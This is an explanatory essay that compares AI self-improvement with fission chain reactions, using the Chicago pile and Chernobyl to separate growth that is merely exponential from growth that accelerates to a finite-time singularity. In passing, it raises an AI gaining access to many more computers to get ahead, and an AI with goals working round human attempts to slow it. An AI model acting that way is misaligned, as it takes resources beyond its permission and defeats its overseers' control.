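# AI self-improvement and nuclear chain reactions: growth when the multiplication factor itself rises

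## How a fission chain reaction grows, and how AI research feeds back on itself

AI self-improvement is the use of AI models to do the research that produces better AI models. In an early essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Both processes feed their output back in as input, and both can go from dying out to growing on their own. Two numbers determine how fast the reaction grows in a nuclear reactor held in one state. Whether AI research follows the same growth law or a faster one depends on how its own versions of those numbers change as the research proceeds.

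### The multiplication factor and the generation time

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter fragments. This process, called fission, releases energy and, on average, a little over two new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape the material, and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The rest cause a second generation of fissions.

The multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of one generation's size to the size of the generation before it. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the building of the first reactor, called it the reproduction factor. In his report on that work, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), he assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission, which means k is 1 when about 45 of every 100 neutrons cause another fission. If k is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the chain dies out.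 At 1, the reactor is critical and the number of neutrons holds steady. Above 1, the number of neutrons grows.

*Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from a training handbook for reactor staff, defines the generation time, τ, as the time that neutrons of one generation take to cause the fissions that produce the next generation.

These two quantities give the growth law directly. Start with N₀ neutrons. One generation later there are kN₀, after two generations k²N₀, and after n generations kⁿN₀. Each generation adds (k − 1)N neutrons and takes a time τ to do so, which for k close to 1 gives

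dN/dt = ((k − 1)/τ) × N, with the solution N(t) = N₀ × exp((k − 1)t/τ).

The growth rate, meaning the proportional increase per unit of time, is therefore (k − 1)/τ. If neither k nor τ changes, the growth rate is the same at every moment, and that constancy is what makes the growth exponential. The doubling time is 0.693 × τ/(k − 1). Reactor engineers more often quote τ/(k − 1) itself, the time in which the power grows by a factor of e, about 2.718. Training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, calls this the reactor period. (Strictly, the growth per generation compounds as the logarithm of k and not as k − 1, but at the values that matter here the two differ by a few hundredths of one per cent.)

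### What sets k

The value of k depends on how the matter that the neutrons travel through is arranged. A large reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface than a small one, because volume grows faster than surface area. A sphere has the least surface area for its volume, so Fermi's team planned a roughly spherical pile.

Materials matter just as much. The first reactor held lumps of uranium in a lattice of graphite, which slows neutrons down and so makes them more likely to cause fission. Impurities in the graphite absorb neutrons, and even small differences in purity measurably changed k. Fermi and colleagues measured 1.032 for uranium oxide in one manufacturer's graphite and 1.039 in another's. Replacing the oxide with uranium metal in the better graphite raised k to about 1.07. All three values are for an infinitely large lattice, from which no neutrons leak. Fermi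 put the average for the mixed lattice in the finished pile at about 1.054, and leakage reduced the working value almost to 1. A single strip of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, was then enough to bring it below 1. Air also captures neutrons, so operators occasionally moved a control rod by a centimetre or two to offset changes in air pressure.

The number of neutrons already present is missing from this list. Neutrons in a reactor are so sparse, compared with the nuclei around them, that they practically never affect one another. A neutron has the same chance of causing a fission in the company of a thousand others as in the company of a trillion. Nor does the reaction use up its fuel at any noticeable rate. At half a watt, the power of the first run, the Chicago pile split about 16 billion nuclei a second, and at that pace its uranium-235 would have lasted more than a billion years.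 So long as the configuration and its conditions stay fixed, k at the end of a run is what it was at the start. (In a reactor that runs hot, k does shift with power. Half a watt does not warm 385 tons of graphite.)

### Delayed neutrons

Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge at the instant of fission. In a reactor that slows its neutrons down, one prompt generation typically lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second, so if k is even slightly above 1, the excess compounds thousands of times a second. In an example from Brigham Young University lecture notes, k is 1.001 and the prompt lifetime is 0.00021 seconds. If all the neutrons were prompt, their population would multiply 117-fold in one second. With delayed neutrons included and k unchanged, it would grow by 1.2 per cent.

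Less than one per cent of the neutrons make this difference. Some fission fragments are unstable and give off a neutron of their own only later, after anything from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. Wartime measurements in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, put the share that arrives at least a hundredth of a second late at 1.0 per cent, give or take 0.2. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, from the same training handbook as the definition above, has a worked example with a delayed share of 0.65 per cent, an average delay of 12.5 seconds, and a prompt generation time of 0.00005 seconds. The average generation time comes to

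0.0065 × 12.5 s + 0.9935 × 0.00005 s ≈ 0.081 s.

Nearly all of that comes from the first term. A few delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation by a factor of about 1,600 and reduce the growth rate by the same factor.

This averaging works only while the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain by themselves. At k = 1.0006, for example, without the delayed 0.65 per cent of neutrons, each generation would be only about 0.994 times the size of the last, so the chain needs the delayed neutrons to grow. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, at roughly 1.0065, the reactor is "prompt critical" and its power climbs at the speed of the prompt generations. Bombs work in this region, and every power reactor stays below it. Some research reactors enter it deliberately for brief pulses, using fuel that the IAEA material describes as specially designed for the purpose.

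### The Chicago pile, 2 December 1942

Fermi's team built the first reactor in a disused squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. They stacked it layer by layer and stopped at the 57th, about one layer past the critical size. Fermi estimated that the multiplication factor, k, was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium control rods removed.

On the day of the test, George Weil, a physicist on the team, drew the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count climbed and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted, because k was still below 1. In the middle of the afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and this time the count kept climbing. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi worked out the rate of rise over one minute on a slide rule, then did it again, and a third time three minutes later, to see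 whether the rate was constant. It was, and he announced that the curve was exponential.

Herbert Anderson, who led one of the two construction crews, remembered the intensity "increasing more and more rapidly", in a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. His recollection is consistent with Fermi's slide-rule calculations, because each minute added more neutrons than the minute before while the percentage added per minute stayed the same.

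Yudkowsky gives the usual figures for the run, a doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, which makes 14 doublings and growth of about 16,000-fold. Fermi, however, reported that with the cadmium fully out, the intensity doubled about every minute and the relaxation time was about two minutes. If relaxation time has its usual meaning, the time to grow by a factor of e, then two minutes corresponds to a doubling every 83 seconds. The handbook's average generation time implies a similar figure, about 94 seconds at k = 1.0006. The two-minute doubling time may be Fermi's relaxation time, mislabeled. Or the rod may not have been fully out that afternoon, in which case k was a little under 1.0006 and the growth was slower.

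The length of the run is uncertain as well. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* puts the start at 3:25 and the shutdown at 3:53, which gives the 28 minutes. A footnote in the department's 1982 pamphlet moves the accepted starting time to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. The Nuclear Museum says Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes, probably counting from his announcement. At 83 seconds per doubling, 17 minutes allows about 12 doublings and 28 minutes about 20. The count of 14 is therefore a reasonable round number for illustration but not a reliable historical figure. The doublings were certainly equal in length, because the recorder traced an exponential rise.

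With the same k but prompt neutrons alone, the chain reaction would have doubled every 0.12 seconds if each generation took a ten-thousandth of a second. This is the source of the often-repeated "tenth of a second". That generation time is probably too short for this pile. Graphite absorbs neutrons so weakly that they last closer to a thousandth of a second in a large graphite lattice, which would have made the doubling time about one second.

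At either speed, the pile would have been harder to control. Its safety rods took about two seconds to drop in, and in that time the reaction in the real pile grew by less than 2 per cent. On prompt neutrons alone, it would have grown more than threefold at the slower estimate and over 100,000-fold at the faster one. With delayed neutrons, the operators could pull the last control strip out, wait a few minutes for the reaction to reach the level they wanted, and push the strip back to the critical position by hand. The team had also built an automatic regulator but hardly used it. With one strip one centimetre off the critical position, Fermi found a relaxation time of about four hours.

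### The loop in AI research

Researchers at an AI company use one model to help develop the next. The model writes and corrects the code for training runs. It also proposes changes to the training method or the data, then sets up, runs and analyses experiments to test them, often on smaller models. The changes that pass go into the next model. If that model is better at these tasks, the next round of research goes faster or finds more. People still set directions and check results, and the experiments need chips and electricity from outside the loop.

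A generation here is one trip round the loop, from an improvement in AI to the research that it speeds up. The generation time may be months if the improvement has to wait for a new model to finish training, or perhaps days if it is a better tool built around an existing model. The quantity that grows is the capability of the models, A. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so A usually stands for software efficiency, which doubles if a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing. The multiplication factor, k, is A after a round divided by A before it, so if every round adds 20 per cent, k is 1.2. If k and the generation time both stay constant, capability grows exponentially, as the number of neutrons did in the Chicago pile. With k at 1.2, ten rounds multiply capability about sixfold, and the next ten multiply it sixfold again.

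Yudkowsky suggested viewing self-improving AI from a distance and asking, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?" He also warned that the analogy was inexact. Nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be a new invention, so he expected growth to look nothing like the smooth, calculable curve of a uranium pile. Commenters objected that Fermi had used a quantitative model to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, while the essay had no such model for AI. That was a fair complaint in 2008. Yudkowsky did suggest looking for a model in the economic literature on "endogenous growth", which models new ideas as something an economy produces through research.

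A change in k would break the comparison, but uneven steps alone would not, because growth would still be exponential on average. In Chicago, the graphite and uranium fixed k, and the neutrons could not change it by adding a 58th layer. A round of AI research, by contrast, produces a new model, which then does the research in the next round. If the new model is better at research than the old one, the second round may add 25 per cent where the first added 20, or may add the same 20 per cent in less time. It may also add only 15 per cent, if the first round used up the easy ideas. In all of these cases (k − 1)/τ is no longer constant, so the exponential solution no longer follows from the equation.

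## Repeating a process and improving the process

Suddenly doubling the number of neutrons in the Chicago pile would not have changed their growth rate. If an AI company's models suddenly became twice as capable, while its staff and chips stayed the same, the growth rate of their capability might rise, fall or stay the same.

That thought experiment gives the definition. Write g for the growth rate, (k − 1)/τ, and let it depend on capability:

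dA/dt = g(A) × A.

Research repeats a process if g is the same at every level of A, and improves the process if g rises with A while everything outside the loop stays fixed. The last condition matters because a change from outside can also raise the growth rate, as it did when George Weil drew the control rod out of the pile.

Everyday usage is looser. A model that designs a better model has improved the research process in the ordinary sense of the words, but by this definition it has only repeated the process if k and the generation time stay where they were. (The unit matters too. Capability that grows exponentially in software efficiency grows in a straight line if one measures it by the logarithm of software efficiency.)

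### Good's machine

The idea that machines would improve the process goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

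I. J. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, and his conclusion depends on it. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives the optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, as a counterexample. Suppose a compiler optimizes its own code and becomes 20 per cent faster. The faster compiler has time to find a few more savings on the next pass. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, the total gain goes from 20 per cent to 24, then to 24.8, and never passes 25. Every version is better than the one before, as in Good's argument, but the process still dies out.

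Yudkowsky writes this as k < 1 because he is counting improvements, and each gain is a fifth the size of the one before. This is easy to confuse with another convention, in which k is the ratio of capability after a round to capability before it. Under that convention, k starts at 1.2 and falls towards 1.

The philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise that Good needed, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes. This "proportionality thesis" holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This would avoid the compiler's problem. But if the increases are percentages, k is constant, because a designer that is 10 per cent better builds a successor that is 10 per cent better than it would otherwise have been. If each round also takes the same time, growth is exponential.

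### Cycles and recursion

Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile as an example in 2008, during a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog the two shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the pile illustrates only what Yudkowsky called a cycle, which arises when someone connects "the output pipe to the input pipe in a repeatable transformation". He argued that even a perfectly regular cycle can have a threshold, so that one more layer of bricks makes an enormous difference.

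Yudkowsky treated recursion separately, in a post the next day and in several more over the following fortnight. Recursion happens when an AI gets the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. His example is a request for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem unless the AI's own memory uses the old method. In that case, the AI can install the new method in itself and tackle its next problem with a better memory. In a nuclear pile, by contrast, a neutron that splits a nucleus leaves the lattice the same for the next neutron.

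Fission is not recursive because splitting one nucleus does not improve the next neutron's chance of splitting another. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) agreed that fission is not recursive, but argued that this is because an atom cannot split twice, which makes a chain reaction more like a forest fire in dry tinder. That reason is wrong, since the Chicago pile had enough fresh nuclei to last a billion years.

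Yudkowsky's mathematical account of recursion is broader than his verbal one. It starts with a quantity that grows along a known curve, y = f(t), and makes its rate of change depend on its own size through the same function, so that dy/dt = f(y). He illustrates this with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total received grows linearly, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth, which is also how the neutrons grew. If f is exponential, the new equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If f is a square root, y grows with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Recursion in this sense is therefore compatible with any behaviour of g.

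Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on this in the comments. If "recursive" means accelerating growth, Hanson wrote, it is an open question whether researchers who speed up their own research are recursive. If it means a loop of factors that encourage one another, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates. Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and said that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, one with the feedback and one without. This is a good definition, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about AI.

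In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky used k for the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its earlier improvements. With k below 1, the gains shrink and the process dies out. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. With k far above 1 and very short cycles, which he called "prompt" after prompt neutrons, an AI rewrites its software or gains access to many more computers, and gets far ahead before anyone can build a new chip factory. The three scenarios differ in the size of k, and none of them requires k to change. With a large, constant k and a constant cycle time, an AI would grow very fast, but only exponentially. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his scale combined several independent dimensions into one.

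He also said he was not arguing by analogy. In a footnote, he wrote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that the pile was only a simple process to start from. Later he described a further difference. If an operator pushes a cadmium rod into a pile, the bricks "will not try to shove the rod back out", whereas an AI with goals may look for a way round an obstacle. That difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to slow such an AI down, but it is separate from the growth law. The growth rate could rise at a company whose models have no goals of their own, because its researchers have better tools.

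### Bostrom's two quantities

In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) replaced the single number with two. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply most of the effort. Beyond a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and any gain in capability then brings a proportional gain in effort. He concludes that growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. The doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios, but it would not shrink, so an AI that does nearly all the work of improving itself can still follow the same growth law as the pile.

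When effort is proportional to intelligence, growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) falls as intelligence rises. If it falls in inverse proportion, doubling intelligence doubles the effort and halves the recalcitrance, so intelligence rises four times as fast. In this equation, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Bostrom gave some reasons to expect recalcitrance to drop around the human level. For instance, a machine that had just learned to read with real understanding could absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He also thought recalcitrance might rise again once the easy gains had been made.

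Benthall (2017) showed in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if recalcitrance increases linearly with intelligence, as effort does, the two increases eventually cancel and intelligence grows only linearly. The algebra is correct, although Benthall was wrong to write that Bostrom had not mentioned the possibility of rising recalcitrance.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that the feedback in AI was as new as Yudkowsky believed. At the start of the debate he described an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the mouse, had come closer than anyone to trying this. He understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computing tools, and he led a skilled team with that aim for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s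 it lost most of its funding and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson argues that dozens of factors usually develop together, with several loops in which growth in one speeds up growth in another, and that the combined result is usually exponential growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three occasions in the last few million years when the overall growth rate rose suddenly and stayed up: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor. Hanson grants that it might make a difference, but thinks it unlikely to let one small project outgrow the rest of the world.

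Yudkowsky replied that people have improved almost everything except the brains that do the improving. Farming supported more inventors, and science taught them better methods, but their brain circuitry has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. He attributed past progress to two optimizers that each stayed roughly constant. Natural selection improved brains at a linear or slightly accelerating pace, and those brains then improved technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace. If technology starts to improve the minds that create it, he expected progress either to flatline or to run away. Anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

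The first part of this reply is strong, because growth in a system with one major component held fixed is a poor guide to growth once that component can change. The keyhole argument is less convincing. A perfectly constant g would be a coincidence, but a g that drifts slowly up or down would be much less of one, and it could give decades of growth that neither stops nor explodes. Hanson's *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008) raises a further objection, that the ability to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully.

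The two sides came close to a test when Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the technology. He guessed that the doubling time of computer power would fall from 18 months to about 17, which would make chipmaking a weak feedback loop. Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, estimated instead that chip design cycles would run hundreds of times faster, although he assumed that the development of manufacturing methods would not speed up at all. In reality, the extra computing had gone into designing chips hundreds of times more complex, and the length of a design cycle had hardly changed.

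These were one engineer's guesses in a comment thread. If they are roughly right, chip design had a strong feedback loop for decades and still produced the steady exponential growth of Moore's law, because each generation of chips was so much harder to design than the last. This supports Hanson's view. Yudkowsky could answer that the engineers were no smarter in 2008 than in 1998, and that an AI would remove this limit. But removing it raises g only if the research does not get harder just as quickly.

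### More copies, faster copies and better successors

Suppose a company rents more computers to run more copies of an unchanged model. Bostrom expects twice the money to buy about twice as many computers in the short term, enough to run about twice as many copies. If the copies earn money and the company spends it on more copies, the copies multiply like neutrons in a chain reaction. Each new copy earns as much as the last, so the percentage growth rate stays the same.

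If the copies work on software efficiency, and better efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, then A determines the size of the research staff. If a staff twice as large also adds twice the percentage per month, g doubles whenever A doubles, so the research has improved its own process even though no copy is any cleverer than before. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers cannot simply divide up the work. Yudkowsky remarks that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

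*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes an extreme case of running the same minds faster, which Yudkowsky called "not the tiniest bit realistic". Chip engineers exist as software on the chips they design, and their factories and robots speed up along with them. Doubling the speed of the chips always takes the engineers 18 months of their own time. By the calendar, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine, and the one after that four and a half, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Because k is 2 in every round, k alone would group this case with the pile, but the generation time halves each round, so g doubles.

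Yudkowsky tested the strength of the loop by imagining that the engineers suddenly received chips from six doublings ahead. The chips would then improve 64 times faster in calendar time. Adding neutrons to a pile does not increase its growth rate in this way. But the 64-fold speedup depends on everything in the loop speeding up. If the factories still ran at human pace, the faster engineers would spend most of their time waiting for them.

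An AI that makes its successor better at research is closest to what Good had in mind. If the successor is better only at something else, such as translation, there is no loop. Even if it is a better researcher, g may not rise, because the next improvements are harder to find and the successor may add only the same percentage as its predecessor did.

The growth rate can fall even when a program can change its own process. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, worked with rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules that governed the rewriting. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered its self-improvement loop more closed than anything in human history or natural selection, but its progress stalled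 even with Lenat stepping in to prune its rules.

### Chernobyl

A fission reactor can also have a growth rate that rises with its output. In the reactors at Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons down, and water carried away the heat and absorbed some of the neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons. When the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, while the graphite went on slowing them. More power therefore made more steam, which raised k. Engineers call this effect of steam a positive void coefficient.

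Other effects normally outweighed the rise in k caused by steam. Uranium fuel absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter, which lowers k, so near full power an increase in power lowered k overall. But at low power, with most of the control rods out, an increase in power raised k. The crew of reactor 4 was running a test in that condition in the early hours of 26 April 1986. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods at first raised k, because their graphite sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived. Power rose, more water turned to steam, and k rose further. Once k was high enough for prompt neutrons alone to sustain the chain reaction, the generation time also fell sharply. Within seconds the power was many times the reactor's full rating, and the explosions that followed destroyed the core.

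The rods contributed to the surge from outside the reaction, but the reaction itself produced the steam. For a few seconds, the neutron population grew at a rising rate partly because it had already grown, which makes this an improving process in the sense defined above.

A fixed k therefore describes an idealised reactor. The Chicago pile came close because its half watt of power produced too little heat to change k noticeably. In a power reactor the output always affects k, and designers try to make k fall as output rises. In the most common designs, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, so boiling lowers k. A bomb's k also falls as the explosion blows the bomb apart.

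The two processes still differ in how far the output can change the growth rate and in whether anyone can calculate the effect beforehand. At Chernobyl, steam could raise k only until there was no water left to boil. Physicists could calculate the size of the effect from the layout of the core, and Soviet specialists knew about it before the accident. The reaction could not produce a better layout. AI research produces new methods, which can change how the next round works in ways that nobody has listed in advance, and no one has a way to calculate g for a model that does not yet exist. The range of possible changes is much wider than in a reactor and includes ones that lower the growth rate, as EURISKO showed.

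## What a rising multiplication factor does to growth

The simplest way to let the growth rate depend on capability is to make it proportional to some power of capability, so that g = cA^ε, where c is a constant. The growth equation then becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε).

The excess exponent, ε, is roughly the percentage by which the growth rate rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. At ε = 0.39, for example, doubling capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. In a research loop where k was 1.20, k could rise to about 1.26 with rounds of the same length, or stay at 1.20 with rounds 24 per cent shorter. The equation gives the same curve either way because it treats growth as continuous. Real research moves in rounds, however, and the fastest kinds of growth depend on how short those rounds can get.

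Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a power function is convenient because changing one number takes the equation from very slow to explosive growth. It is also a very specific choice, and AI research may not follow it.

### Three kinds of growth

Dividing both sides by A^(1+ε) and integrating gives, for any ε except zero,

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε),

where A₀ is the capability at the start and g₀ is the growth rate at the start.

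If ε is negative, the expression in brackets increases steadily and capability rises as a power of time. At ε = −1 growth is linear, which is what Benthall found when resistance to improvement rose in step with intelligence. At ε = −0.5 capability eventually grows with the square of time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this regime as "fizzling out", but capability keeps rising without limit while its growth rate dwindles. Ord notes in a footnote that diminishing returns of this kind can't stop the rise by themselves. No fixed value of ε reproduces the case of the optimizing compiler, which never gets more than 25 per cent faster.

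If ε is zero, the equation is the one for the Chicago pile, and growth is exponential.

If ε is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks, and it reaches zero at

T* = 1/(ε × g₀).

At T* the formula gives infinite capability, so T* is a finite-time singularity. This growth is hyperbolic, because capability follows a power law in the time remaining. At any moment, the growth rate equals 1/ε divided by the time left until T*. Whatever the value of ε, the growth rate has therefore doubled when half the time to T* has passed, and it is ten times its starting value when nine-tenths has passed.

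Capability can become infinite by a finite date even if its growth doesn't follow the curve exactly. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove that if capability always grows at least as fast as the equation gives for some positive ε, it becomes infinite no later than T*. If it never grows faster than the equation gives with ε at zero or below, it stays finite at every date.

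### How much time is left

The same integration gives the time that capability takes to double from any level:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−ε)) / (ε × g).

Once capability has doubled, g is 2^ε times as large, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. The doubling times form a geometric series, and for positive ε that series has a finite sum:

time left = current doubling time / (1 − 2^(−ε)),

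where the current doubling time is the time that the doubling now starting will take.

The ratio of the time left to the current doubling time depends only on ε, so it stays the same all along the curve. At ε = 1 it is 2, as it was for Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers, who speed up along with their own chips. At ε = 0.1 it is about 15. At ε = 0.39 it is about 4.2, so about 4.2 years are left when the doubling time is a year, and about 4.2 weeks when it is a week.

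Small differences in ε therefore shift the date greatly. If the current doubling takes 4.5 months, the time left is 9 months at ε = 1, 19 months at 0.39, 67 months at 0.1 and 54 years at 0.01. In the last case, ten doublings would raise capability a thousandfold but shorten the doubling time only from 4.5 months to 4.2.

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case in this equation because it requires ε to be exactly zero. But if ε were slightly above or below zero, growth would still look exponential for years. Yudkowsky's "keyhole" argument does not account for these near-zero values.

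### Nineteen months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the equation to AI research that no longer needs human researchers. They take ε = 0.39 from historical data on research effort and results. They start from an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, so A here is software efficiency in training.

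If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, the next five take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months.

The table compares this case with a constant doubling time and with the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 31 per cent longer than the one before. In all three, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The entries show capability as a multiple of its starting value.

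| Months elapsed | Lengthening doublings (ε = −0.39) | Constant doublings (ε = 0) | Shortening doublings (ε = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 13.5 | 5.4 | 8 | 24 |
| 18 | 7.9 | 16 | 1,900 |

After nine months, almost halfway to the singularity, the accelerating process is only 30 per cent ahead of the steady one, but after 18 months it is ahead by a factor of more than a hundred.

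Chan and colleagues calculate when progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, and do not use the 19-month figure. They find that this would happen after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, giving about 17 months. This agrees with nine-tenths of 19. At ten times the starting speed, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that ε stays at 0.39 and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slows the research.

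*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that "a doubling time of 4.5 months" has two readings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity falls at 19.00 months. If 4.5 months instead expresses the initial growth rate, as 0.693 divided by that rate, growth speeds up during the first doubling, which takes 3.94 months, and the singularity falls at 16.65 months. The second reading is arguably better for published doubling times, which generally come from fitting a steady trend to past data. The first is easier to follow because it starts from a doubling of known length.

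A similar calculation for the Chicago pile shows how much the fixed k mattered. If k had risen with the number of neutrons enough to give ε = 0.39, and the first doubling had taken 83 seconds, the equation would have given an infinite number of neutrons in just under six minutes. With k fixed, Fermi could let the reaction run several times that long and stop it at half a watt.

### Two thresholds

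The comparison with fission makes it easy to confuse two thresholds, k = 1 and ε = 0. A process grows if k is above 1 and shrinks if k is below 1. While it grows, its growth rate rises if ε is above 0, falls if ε is below 0, and stays constant if ε is exactly 0, which gives steady exponential growth. The Chernobyl reactor was past both thresholds for a few seconds. The Chicago pile crossed the first when George Weil pulled out the control rod for the last time, but it never crossed the second because its growth rate didn't depend on how many neutrons it held.

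The first threshold matters little in AI research. A nuclear pile constantly loses neutrons and has to replace them, but a training method that works today will still work next year. Capability therefore rarely falls, and k is above 1 whenever a round of research makes any progress. People argue instead about the second threshold, the acceleration threshold, where AI progress starts to speed itself up even with the number of researchers and chips held fixed.

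Yudkowsky's 2013 report conflates the multiplication factor k with the exponent 1 + ε. It introduces k through the nuclear pile, where any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth. Two pages later, Yudkowsky infers that k for the world economy is roughly 1, but slightly above it, because the economy's growth "has neither collapsed below exponential nor exploded above". Both statements can be true, since a k slightly above 1 gives slow exponential growth. However, the wording suggests that k = 1 gives exponential growth and a larger k gives something faster, which is true of the exponent but not of k.

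One reader pointed out that in the pile's equation, growth is never faster than exponential while k is constant, however large k is. Another took k = 1 to mean steady linear growth. That is correct if k is the ratio of each gain to the previous one, as in Yudkowsky's compiler example, but not if k is the ratio of each level to the previous one, as with neutrons.

Later in the same report, Yudkowsky distinguishes the thresholds more carefully, describing the economy as having "roughly linear (but with multiplication factor k > 1)" returns on investment. Linear returns mean that doubling the investment doubles the return, so ε is zero, and a k above 1 means that the economy grows.

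The speed of growth depends on how long each generation lasts as well as on k. A savings account that pays 2 per cent a year has a k of 1.02, far higher than the Chicago pile's, but each generation lasts a year, so the savings take 35 years to double.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses the word "critical" for a different threshold than nuclear physicists do. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback, meaning how much better AI speeds up later research, by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The result is a "reproduction number", and the system is "critical" when it equals 1. In the simplest version of the model, with no delay in the loop, ε is the first of these two quantities minus the second, so a reproduction number of 1 means ε = 0. A physicist would call the Chicago pile supercritical on the afternoon of the test, but a research programme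 growing just as steadily would be only critical in Burtsev's sense.

Burtsev's number, ε, describes what happens to a small lead. If two companies have identical research programmes and one is 1 per cent ahead in capability, it stays 1 per cent ahead when ε is zero. The percentage gap widens when ε is positive and closes when ε is negative, regardless of how fast both companies are moving. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips raises c in the growth equation, which speeds everything up but doesn't change ε.

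Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research has passed the acceleration threshold. The growth equation supports this. A programme whose capability grows by 15 per cent a month with ε = −0.39 is growing fast, but its growth is slowing. One that grows by 1 per cent a month with ε = 0.39 has passed the threshold, but its singularity is 21 years away and its growth would look unremarkable for the first few years.

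### Acceleration without a singularity

In the equation with a fixed power of A, a growth rate that rises with capability always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power and is not true of acceleration in general. Take any growth equation dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to go from A₀ to infinity is

T* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

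If f stays positive and the integral is finite, capability reaches infinity at T*. If the integral is infinite, capability is finite at every date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Jafari and colleagues use the same test under its older mathematical name, the Osgood condition.

When growth is exponential, the growth rate f(A) is proportional to A. Every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. When f(A) = A^(1+ε) with ε positive, the doubling times shrink geometrically, so infinitely many doublings take only a finite time.

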